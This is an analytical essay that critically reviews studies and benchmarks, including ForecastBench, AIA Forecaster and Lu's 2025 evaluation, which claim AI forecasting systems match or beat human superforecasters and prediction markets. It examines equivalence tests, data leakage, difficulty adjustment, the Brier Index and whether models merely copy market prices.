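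Schoenegger and colleagues also did not fix the margin beforehand. They preregistered their main tests but not this one, and they set the margin at half a standard deviation of the scores, so it widens as the scores become noisier.

Their test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.041 for the gap between the crowds, so the minimum detectable difference is about 0.115. The sample-size formula for equivalence tests then gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the two crowds are exactly equal:

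| Margin (Brier score) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.081 | about 70 |
| 0.02 | about 1,100 |
| 0.01 | about 4,500 |

With 31 questions, the test had only about a 24% chance of passing even if the crowds were equally good. It passed because the observed gap happened to be very small.

These numbers would be lower with a paired test, which is the better analysis because both crowds answered the same questions. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. If the two crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would need a little over half as many questions. However, at least seven of the 31 questions concerned the war in Gaza or its effects, such as attacks on Red Sea shipping, so the effective number of questions was probably below 31.

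The human baseline was also weaker than it sounds. The 925 human forecasters mentioned in the abstract include everyone who made at least one forecast during the tournament, and probably far fewer had answered a given question by its second day. The FutureSearch researchers pointed out that the models were at a disadvantage, because nine of the 12 had no internet access and so usually lacked the latest news.

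The study does show that the models' median forecast beat a constant forecast of 50% (p = 0.026). It provides less support for combining models as the reason, because GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. With so few questions, GPT-4's lead could easily be luck too.

Schoenegger and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. They thank two of the FutureSearch researchers for helping them find and correct a coding error in the equivalence test. In the published version, they describe the margin as wide and say they cannot establish equivalence within a narrow one. They also changed "match" to "rival" in the title and use "statistically indistinguishable" in the abstract. That phrase is accurate, but it would also be true of many forecasters of unequal skill tested on 31 questions.

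### The "superhuman" claim of 2024

*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) reports that a small group of AI agents with search and other tools can match human accuracy without further training. According to the FutureSearch researchers, the paper's questions came from the play-money site Manifold on April 15, 2024, and resolved within two weeks. Many such markets have few traders, so their prices are a weak baseline. The human forecasts were from April 15, but the models made theirs on an unspecified later date and relied on Google's date filter to exclude newer information. El Lahib and colleagues later found that this filter often fails. The FutureSearch researchers also found that an example of the system's reasoning used invented base rates because its search had not found any real ones.

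The boldest claim came in September 2024, when Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* that their system outperformed the Metaculus crowd. The system consisted of two GPT-4o prompts and a basic news search. A social media post saying that AI could now predict the future "at a superhuman level" had over half a million views within two days.

Critics raised two possible sources of leakage. GPT-4o might have known about events after its stated cutoff of October 2023, and its news search might have returned articles from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues tested that cutoff using the Biden–Xi meeting, but the result was inconclusive. These objections were good reasons to repeat the forecasting test, but they did not show how much of the lead was due to leakage.

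Two other objections were more damaging. Halawi tested the system on different questions and reported that it did not match the crowd. This is evidence that the claim does not generalize, but it does not show whether leakage, luck or easier questions produced the original result. The FutureSearch researchers noted that the system beat the crowd only after Phan and colleagues statistically adjusted its probabilities. They suggested checking whether it would still win if the human forecasts were adjusted the same way.

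The critics proposed that "superhuman" should mean consistently beating the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good platform. One reader objected that this is a very high bar because the crowd already beats almost every individual, and the critics agreed that it was high. By their standard, a model could forecast better than most people on Metaculus and still not be human-level.

### An average compared with a median

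*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with experts instead of crowds. It tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions, 334 from July to September 2024 and 130 from October and November. The models received summaries of recent news and made five forecasts for each question. This was a backtest, because many of the models came out in 2025, after the questions had resolved. The models' stated training cutoffs were earlier than the questions, but only by three days for the two DeepSeek models.

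OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the larger set, at 0.135. Lu concluded that models had surpassed the human crowd but were still far behind the experts (Metaculus' Pros), though the comparisons support neither conclusion.

The crowd's score of 0.149 came from Halawi and colleagues' questions, which covered a different period and were partly from other platforms. Lu acknowledges that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable. The whole difference of 0.014 could be due to one set having more predictable questions.

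The comparison with experts has a more basic problem. Lu reports a score of 0.0225 for them, a sixth of o3's 0.135, but the experts' score is a median over the questions and o3's is an average. The median is usually much lower because most forecasts are fairly close to the outcome and a few are badly wrong. The experts' average was 0.157, which is worse than o3's.

| Questions | Experts' median | Experts' average | o3's average |
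|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 0.023 (157 questions) | 0.157 | 0.135 (334 questions) |
| October and November 2024 | 0.020 (41 questions) | 0.122 | 0.138 (130 questions) |

This fault did change the result, because the large expert lead disappears when both sides use averages. That does not show that o3 was better, because the experts answered fewer than half of the questions, each side led in one of the two periods, and neither gap is much larger than its standard error. A fair test would compare o3 with the experts only on the questions the experts answered.

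Lu's conclusion may still have been right for 2024 models. In Metaculus' comparison, the Pros significantly outperformed the best bots in early 2025, although those bots predated o3.

Lu also checked for leakage. For the smaller set, she collected the news on the day each question opened, so it could not contain later information. For the larger set, she collected it later, using a date filter. The models scored about the same on both, which she took as a sign that summarized news may be less prone to leakage. But the sets contained different questions, so the minimum detectable difference in o3's score is about 0.05, and the check could have missed a large amount of leakage.

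The evidence for progress between models is much stronger. On the larger set, o3 beat GPT-4o by 0.053, or about 3.5 standard errors even without a paired analysis. Prompt choice had a similarly large effect. When Lu asked o3 to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, its score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

### A backtest against superforecasters

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Ten agents search for news and forecast independently, and a supervisor agent runs further searches to resolve their disagreements. The last step, called Platt scaling, moves the probability p away from 50%:

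p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a = √3.

This adjustment turns a forecast of 60% into 67% and one of 90% into 98%. The developers added it because they found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. They tested the system on ForecastBench and on heavily traded prediction markets.

| Test | AIA Forecaster | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.108 | 0.111 (superforecasters) | 0.15 |
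| ForecastBench, later version, 602 questions | 0.110 | 0.115 (superforecasters) | 0.09 |
| ForecastBench, 76 market questions | 0.075 | 0.074 (superforecasters) | 0.43 |
| Liquid markets, 1,610 forecasts | 0.126 | 0.111 (market price) | 0.06 |
| Live markets, 64 questions | 0.100 | 0.111 (market price) | not given |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the system matches superforecasters on ForecastBench. They did not run an equivalence test, but the first p-value allows a rough one. If that p-value is one-sided, the standard error of the gap is about 0.0033, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.002 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.009 in the system's. This would support a claim of equality within 0.01, which is far stronger evidence than Schoenegger and colleagues had.

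However, that interval treats the 498 questions as independent. The superforecasters answered only 200 questions in a single set, so many of the 498 must be repeats of those questions with different resolution dates. If this repetition and other shared causes made the standard error 1.7 times as large, the interval would extend beyond 0.01.

Alur and colleagues may also have benefited from the winner's curse, because they compared search methods, ways of combining forecasts and statistical corrections on ForecastBench, mostly on the same 498 questions that they used for the main result. Halawi and colleagues had kept separate questions for such choices. Alur and colleagues did limit the risk of overfitting their correction by taking its value, √3, from earlier research instead of fitting it to the test questions. When they fitted the correction to Halawi and colleagues' questions, the score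 was 0.1104, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.1110.

They also answered FutureSearch's objection to Phan and colleagues' adjustment. When they applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts too, using the scaling value that most improved them, the AIA Forecaster remained slightly ahead.

### How well the leakage checks worked

Alur and colleagues took leakage more seriously than most earlier researchers. They found, for example, that a search limited to July 2024 returned a chess player's rating from December. They blocked some pages that often leaked later information and had a language model check 4,411 search results for it, which flagged 236.

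They then checked 502 results by hand. Of the 81 the model had flagged, 16 contained leaks, as did 9 of the 421 it had not flagged. From these counts, they estimated that 1.65% of all results contained leaks. But flagged results were three times as common in the hand-checked sample as in the full set, so the sample overstates how well the model caught leaks. Applying each group's leak rate to the full set gives about 47 leaks among the flagged results and 89 among the others, or 3.1% of all results. By this estimate, the model missed about two-thirds of the leaks.

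Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. A stricter check replaced the forecast with 50% on any question with at least five flags, which gave a score of 0.1166. The leaks the model flagged therefore had little effect, but these checks don't measure the effect of leaks it missed. If missed leaks improved the score on one forecast in fifty by 0.13, about the gain that El Lahib and colleagues measured with leaked pages, the average score would improve by about 0.003, which is roughly the system's lead over the superforecasters. Leakage could therefore explain the lead, but it would have to be much more common to hide a large deficit.

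The same paper contains the clearest example of leakage inflating a score. When Alur and colleagues tried different models in their system on the liquid markets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, better than every other model and the market price. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result "a mirage". They did not measure its score without the leaks, so we don't know how much the leaks improved it.

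They used o3 for the main results because its training data should end before the questions begin. They give its cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. If the later date is correct, the cutoff is still before July 2024, when the ForecastBench forecasts were due, so the discrepancy does not affect the main result.

### Liquid markets and a small live test

The system did worse against markets with real trading. Alur and colleagues selected 322 markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025, and forecast each as of five dates. The market price was more accurate than the system by 0.015. This gap just misses the usual threshold for significance, but it is more than four times the system's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Leaked search results would help the system and not the historical market price, so they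 cannot explain why the system lost.

The system's forecasts did contain information that the market price did not. The best combination of the two gave the market price about two-thirds of the weight and the system about one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 47% for the system's share. The combination scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the market alone. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore still be useful to someone who already has the market price.

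Alur and colleagues also ran the system on open markets from August 15 to 21, 2025, so the outcomes could not have leaked. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed, and the system's score was better than the market's by 0.011. Its forecasts in the wider live test typically differed from market prices by about 23 percentage points. With that much disagreement, the minimum detectable difference for 64 markets is about 0.08, so the lead is almost no evidence of which was better. The test was large enough to show that search helped, because without search the system scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%.

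Live results since then support Halawi and colleagues' finding that the systems of 2024 were less accurate than good human forecasts. The 2026 results support Alur and colleagues' claim that AI can approach expert accuracy, but none of the live results support the claim that GPT-4o was already superhuman.

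## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench is a live evaluation, so it avoids most of the leakage that makes backtests hard to trust. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed parity between language models and superforecasters. The weak point of that claim is the human baseline, which comes from a single round of superforecasts from July 2024.

### How a round works

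ForecastBench holds a new round every two weeks. The institute draws 500 questions ten days before forecasts are due, publishes them at midnight UTC on the due date, and gives teams 24 hours to submit (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

Half of the questions, which the institute calls "dataset" questions, come from templates applied to data series. One in September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400m individual medley a month later. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half, called "market" questions, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and need only one forecast each.

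The institute averages the scores for market questions and dataset questions separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters had scores for 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset forecasts by August 2026, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset forecast. The 521 forecasts come from about 110 questions, each scored at several resolution dates.

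ForecastBench has three leaderboards. The baseline board is for models without tools or market prices. The parity claim is based on the tournament board, which allows any method, including search and combinations of models. A system appears on the tournament board 50 days after its first submission. Until then it can appear on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

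When the institute relaunched the benchmark in October 2025, the best AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had not answered any of the superforecasters' questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

To make such comparisons, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

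score = forecaster's average error + question's difficulty + noise.

Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 and Model A scores 0.13 on a set of questions from 2024. On a set from 2026, Model A scores 0.16 and Model B scores 0.12. Model B's raw score is worse than the superforecasters'. But Model A did 0.03 worse on the 2026 set, so the method counts those questions as 0.03 harder and subtracts 0.03 from Model B's score. This puts Model B at 0.09 on the 2024 scale, ahead of the superforecasters.

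This works only if Model A was equally good at both times. If 0.01 of the rise in its score came from outdated knowledge, the newer questions were only 0.02 harder, and Model B tied with the superforecasters. The institute reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But knowledge also ages within a year, and comparing 2024 with 2026 relies on several generations of models, so small errors that all favor the newer systems could add up.

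For market questions on the tournament board, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date, so a forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's. On the 57 resolved questions, superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. This adjustment does not depend on aging models, but it assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the adjustment understates how much AI systems have improved.

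The mix of questions could also affect how well forecasters do against the market. *The Copier Line* shows that the average ForecastBench entrant does best against the market when the price is near 50%. But when it reweights the superforecasters' questions to match the mix in the full pool, their edge over the market changes only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the mix of easy and hard market questions does not explain the result.

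The institute tested the adjustment by simulation in a report called *Updated Ranking Methodology*. According to *The Copier Line*, the test compared each scoring method's ranking of simulated forecasters with their ranking by true skill. The correlation was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for a peer score, 0.78 for a score relative to a reference forecast and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. Adjusting for difficulty is clearly better than ignoring it. But a claim of parity requires measuring a small gap between two forecasters near the top, and a correlation of 0.91 does not show that the method can do this.

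The same report includes an analysis of how quickly rankings settle. After 50 days, rankings on market questions had a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter stayed there. The waiting period therefore removes much of the noise, but a system can still rank near the top because it was lucky in its first few weeks.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown scores on a scale where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

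(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On the rescaled index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 converts to 70.6, and the best AI score of 0.103 converts to 67.9.

The institute first said that the index was strictly proper, but Kučinskas and colleagues later added a correction. The error is easiest to see with one question, where the index equals 100 minus the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 58 points by forecasting 70% and 70 points by forecasting 100%. With hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears because the index averages the squared errors before taking the square root.

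Index values from different dates are not comparable, because the institute adds the average difficulty of all resolved questions back to each adjusted score before it takes the square root. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their edge over the market was unchanged. The pool of questions had become harder, with the market's average Brier score rising from about 0.056 to 0.077.

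This also affects percentage comparisons. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published that April, Good Judgment wrote that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). At August's average difficulty, the same gap of 0.020 would have made the AI system's error only a third larger.

The choice of scale even changes the date on which the institute expected AI to catch up.

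| Published | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap | Projected parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | November 2026 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 | March 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 70.6 | 67.9 | 2.7 | May 2027 |

These dates come from straight lines fitted to the scores of a few leading models, and their 95% intervals are about two years wide. The July 2026 announcement came before all three projected dates but within all three intervals.

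### What the July 2026 announcement claimed

The highest-ranked AI system on the tournament board was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then analyzes those models' reasoning and produces the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether this system and three others each differed from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

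None of these is close to significant, and the institute called the systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. It also cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that new resolutions could change the scores. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

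All four tests also use the same superforecaster scores, so they are not independent evidence. If the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, every AI system looks better by comparison.

The institute did not report an equivalence test, but its figures for market questions allow a rough one. By August, Cassi's edge over the market was 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' edge was 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). The difference is 0.0047 in Cassi's favor, with a standard error of about 0.0124 implied by the two intervals. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.016 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.025 in Cassi's. This supports equality only within a margin of about 0.025, which is larger than the superforecasters' edge over the market.

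The overall score is more precise because it also uses dataset questions, but the market half alone contributes a standard error of 0.0062. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that its gap to the superforecasters is about 0.23 standard errors, so the smallest margin within which it could count as equal to them is 0.23 + 1.645 = 1.87 standard errors. That is at least 0.012, the value if the dataset half had no error. For Google DeepMind's entry, with a p-value of 0.14, the margin is 2.73 standard errors, or at least 0.017 if its market score is as noisy as Cassi's. The best AI systems trailed by 0.017 in March.

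The best estimate is still that Cassi's system was about as accurate as the superforecasters had been in 2024, but the data don't show that the two were equal to within 0.01.

The result also reflects some selection, since Cassi's entry was the best of 273 on the board. A superforecaster made this point before the announcement, in a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The median superforecaster in that survey nevertheless expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

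Cassi's lead on market questions came from a short period. Its first round appears to have been on May 10, 2026, the date in the entry's name, and it passed the superforecasters 50 days later, on June 29. So by August its market score covered only questions that had resolved within about three months. An open-ended question such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" can resolve that early only if the answer is Yes, which biases the early results toward Yes. This bias affects the score of market prices too, but a system that tends to give higher probabilities than the market would gain from it. The superforecasters' questions have had two years to resolve, so the bias should affect their score less.

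### The limits of one human round

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days in July 2024 and assigned each of them 20 of the 200 questions, though they could also answer others. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116).

That first analysis included unresolved market questions, which the researchers scored against the latest crowd forecast in place of the actual outcome. The current market score uses only resolved questions, 57 of the 90 that the superforecasters received.

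The interval around the superforecasters' edge implies a standard error of about 0.0086. AI systems can answer thousands more questions to make their own scores more precise, but that won't reduce this error. Even if Cassi's edge over the market were known exactly, the minimum detectable difference between Cassi and the superforecasters would be 0.024. Even if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would need about 360 resolved market questions, instead of 57, to give an 80% chance of showing that the two are equal within 0.01.

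More of the remaining 33 questions will eventually resolve. Even if all of them did, and the scores varied as much as before, the standard error would fall only to about 0.0069.

These figures treat the 57 questions as independent, although the forecasts were all due on July 21, 2024. If the score differences had a correlation of 0.02, the 57 questions would provide as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error would rise to 0.0125, and the superforecasters' edge over the market would no longer be significant.

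The timing may also have put the superforecasters at a disadvantage. They worked on the questions over nine days, while AI teams now submit within the last 24 hours, so some human forecasts may have been several days old by the due date. Across 3,175 resolved questions, *The Copier Line* found that market prices from the due date had a Brier score 0.0076 better than prices from ten days before, a larger difference than Cassi's 0.0047 lead on market questions.

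### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and owns the trademark "Superforecaster", replied to the announcement within days. It would lose business if customers thought software could forecast as well as superforecasters. Some of its objections are stronger than others, so they should be assessed separately.

The strongest objection is the lack of shared questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch, the company's head, quotes the institute as confirming that newer models and outside entrants have answered none of the superforecasters' questions. The superforecasters may also have improved since 2024, as Bastani and colleagues noted, partly by using language models. The institute accepts that the comparison is becoming less reliable, and its remedy is a new round with superforecasters.

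Good Judgment also argues that the study left out what makes its forecasters good. *Not So Fast* describes them as working "largely alone, with minimal updating", and cites a randomized trial in which teams forecast better than individuals. That description is only partly right. Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and discuss every question from about halfway through the nine days. But the superforecasters did not work in established teams, and they could not revise their forecasts in later weeks. AI systems can't revise a submitted forecast either, but the rule excludes updating, a skill that Good Judgment's customers pay for.

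The company says that even its smallest projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the study. The larger number alone would probably make little difference. If each forecaster has an independent error of 15 percentage points and the group averages its forecasts, the error adds 0.15²/8 = 0.0028 to the expected Brier score with eight people and 0.0014 with 16. Discussion and updating could help more, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

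A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's relaunch post made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd. That objection was reasonable for the GPT-4.5 results, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Another objection is that developers now know the templates and data sources of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. A team could build a statistical model for each template and do well on half of the benchmark without any skill at judging unusual events. This wouldn't be leakage, because the forecasts would be genuine, but the score would be weak evidence of skill on other questions. The institute partly agrees. It wrote that market questions are in some ways a better test of human-like forecasting, and announced new dataset questions for autumn 2026.

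That is why it gave so much attention to Cassi's lead on market questions. Good Judgment replied that many market questions are also data questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. It also asked whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or mostly repeating market prices, since GPT-4.5 had largely copied the prices it was shown.

As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system was only as accurate as the market. The company says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut when the market-implied probability was a little over 90%, and the cut happened. This is weak evidence because the test covered few decisions. It went back only to November 2024, and the Federal Reserve makes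 eight scheduled decisions a year. The differences in accuracy can also be tiny, since forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by just 0.0064 when the event happens.

### Early leads on the preliminary board

Good Judgment's warning about the preliminary board has more support. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board, and some commentators took this as evidence of parity. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters.

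Such reversals are likely because a system appears on the board once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Nearly all its scores at that point therefore come from one-week forecasts in a single round. With a correlation of 0.02 between scores, 225 questions are equivalent to about 41 independent ones. Systems that are lucky in their first week rise above the superforecasters, and many fall back later.

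In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on this board, with three from the company Torchcast at the top. It said the rankings were not final but that its stability analysis suggested they were robust, and it expected many of these systems to stay ahead on dataset questions. With more systems ahead, it is less likely that every lead was luck. But the systems are all compared with the same human baseline and may share underlying models, so the 17 leads are much weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be.

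### The new superforecaster round

In its July announcement, the institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have been published by early December. In November, Alexander (2026) cited the announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as part of his evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. That is stronger than the institute's own claim, which was that parity was likely and that the results did not favor AI being better.

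Good Judgment's own comparison is also out of date. In July it said that Metaculus' Pros were beating AI systems "by a large margin", but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A new round would give the superforecasters and current AI systems the same questions at the same time, so comparing them would require no difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment objects that a single round would solve the problem only temporarily, because later AI systems would again be compared with an outdated human baseline. It wants a continuing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers. Hatch says that the company has invited the leading AI developers to a direct competition and that none had accepted as of his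 post.

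## Market prices in the prompt: forecasting or copying

A program that submits a prediction market's price as its forecast will be exactly as accurate as the market, even if it contains no information about the event. Entrants on ForecastBench's tournament board can do this, because each market question comes with a market price recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Matching the crowd on these questions is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a forecaster has to improve on the price to provide stronger evidence.

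### GPT-4.5 and the shown price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on market questions, although several newer models had been added since its release in February. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly copying the market prices shown in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was 0.5 percentage points.

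The small median distance is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. According to *The Copier Line*, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and most sensible forecasters would nearly agree on those. The correlation is harder to explain this way. If the shown prices had a standard deviation of 35 points, a correlation of 0.994 would leave typical differences of only about 4 points. The AIA Forecaster's live forecasts differed from market prices by about 23 points.

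Bastani and colleagues add that a model with a search engine could look up the current market price, which would be a better shortcut than copying the one in the prompt. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants do this. Removing the price from the prompt therefore does not guarantee that a model forecasts without using market prices.

### What an exact copy would score

*The Copier Line*, published under a pseudonym in August 2026 with its method and code, calculates the score a copier would get. It uses the difficulty adjustment and Brier Index that Bastani and colleagues and Kučinskas and colleagues describe.

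An exact copy of the due-date price has an adjusted score of zero. With the average difficulty of 0.0769 on August 11, that converts to 72.3 on the index. But entrants receive the older shown price, whose Brier score is 0.0076 worse. Submitting it unchanged would score

(1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.93.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Institute's own models without the price | 51.5 |
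| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the shown price | 70.9 |
| Exact copy of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecast that exactly copied the price shown in the prompt. Readers cannot see this from the leaderboard because it omits that forecast's score. *The Copier Line* recommends adding it.

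The score from copying the market price depends on the questions, so the institute would have to recalculate it regularly. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3 in April, four points more than in August. On the ForecastBench questions that Murphy used, submitting the price shown in the prompt scored about 81.5. A score of 75 would therefore be better than copying on the August questions but much worse on Murphy's.

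### Testing 527 entries against the market

*The Copier Line* also tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. With the false discovery rate controlled at 5%, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

It describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date. An exact copy of the shown price would score about 0.0076 worse than that later price, and with thousands of questions a gap of that size could be significant. Some of the 442 may therefore be no worse than an exact copy of the shown price.

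Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017), but both leads are significant only without a correction for the 527 tests. The next best entry had a p-value of 0.035.

An entry named before the test does not need this correction, because it has only one chance to do well by luck. *The Copier Line* argues that Cassi and the superforecasters were both named beforehand, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi in July and Good Judgment then defended the superforecasters.

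This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human baseline before it had any results. The argument is much weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already ahead on the same leaderboard. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as accurate as the market and their errors were independent, the best of them would reach a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. Cassi's forecasts on questions published after the July announcement would be a fairer test.

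### Running the same model with and without the price

The institute runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* compared 30 such pairs of runs. Adding the price improved the score in 29 of them, and the median gain was 15.7 index points. The models without the price scored little better than 50 points, the score for always answering 50%. Even with the price, they did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged.

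The rise from 51.5 to 68.1 corresponds to about 0.13 on the Brier score, five times the 2024 gap between superforecasters and the best model. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found a smaller typical gain of 0.033 in 46 pairs of runs from July 2024, although all 17 underlying models improved. It is unclear why the two estimates differ so much.

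*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that models without the price were far behind the market. It compared the average of several models' forecasts on 208 Manifold questions with the market price in August 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs. The models' Brier score was about twice the market's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models with earlier cutoffs, which had older information than the market.

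These results don't show how much Cassi's system relies on market prices, because it also searches for news and nobody has published a comparison of its forecasts with and without prices. An earlier Cassi entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment towards the crowd, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't mention one in its description of Cassi's method. Cassi could test this reliance by submitting a second version that cannot see market prices.

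### Why a good forecaster uses the price

*The Copier Line* stresses that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. It may have copied the price it was shown, looked up a newer one, or done its own research and agreed with the market. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so we can't tell which.

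The superforecasters also saw the market price for all 90 of their market questions, so their comparison with AI systems was fair in this respect. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is also good forecasting, since it is easy to get and usually accurate.

When an event has an active market, users can already see the price, so a forecasting system helps them only to the extent that it improves on that price. For events that no market covers, users need to know how well the system forecasts without a price, which the tournament's market score does not measure. The dataset questions are better evidence of this because they have no market price, although their templates make them unlike most questions people ask.

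### What a forecast adds to the price

Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score shows who beat the price, but it doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because all their scores shift by the same amount. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, illustrates this with the first ForecastBench round. All 130 model entries did worse than the market, and 14 of the top 15 had received the price, so a ranking by "edge over the market" would have put the entries that copied the price most closely at the top.

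To measure what a forecast adds to the price, Vaticinus Research fitted one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. The gain is how much the second model improves on the first in average logarithmic score. With N questions, even a column of random numbers would improve the fit by about 1/(2N), so the researchers subtracted that amount from the gain.

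Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the average gain from language models was about 0.001 and did not rise over time. Individual superforecasters took part in one round, where their average gain was 0.091, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9%.

The superforecasters may owe much of this gain to newer information. The price in this analysis appears to be the shown price, which was ten days old by the due date. It had a Brier score of 0.131 on 56 of the superforecasters' questions, against 0.087 for their median forecast. *The Copier Line* reports a score of 0.100 for the due-date price on almost the same questions, so using the newer price removes more than half of the superforecasters' lead. The superforecasters could read the news and look up current prices during those ten days, while a model without search could not.

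Search may also explain why Alur and colleagues found that their system should get about a third of the weight when combined with the market price. Vaticinus Research found a somewhat larger gain, 0.004, for outside teams' systems, many of which use search or other tools. That gain falls to almost zero without the best round, so it is weak evidence.

### Trading profit as a test

A model that only copies the market price seems unable to pass a test based on trading profits. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a trader who sees a price of 40 cents and thinks the probability is 40% has no reason to buy or sell. Buying is profitable on average only if the true probability exceeds the price by more than the trading costs. Traders also risk real money, and they may find only a few contracts for sale at the quoted price.

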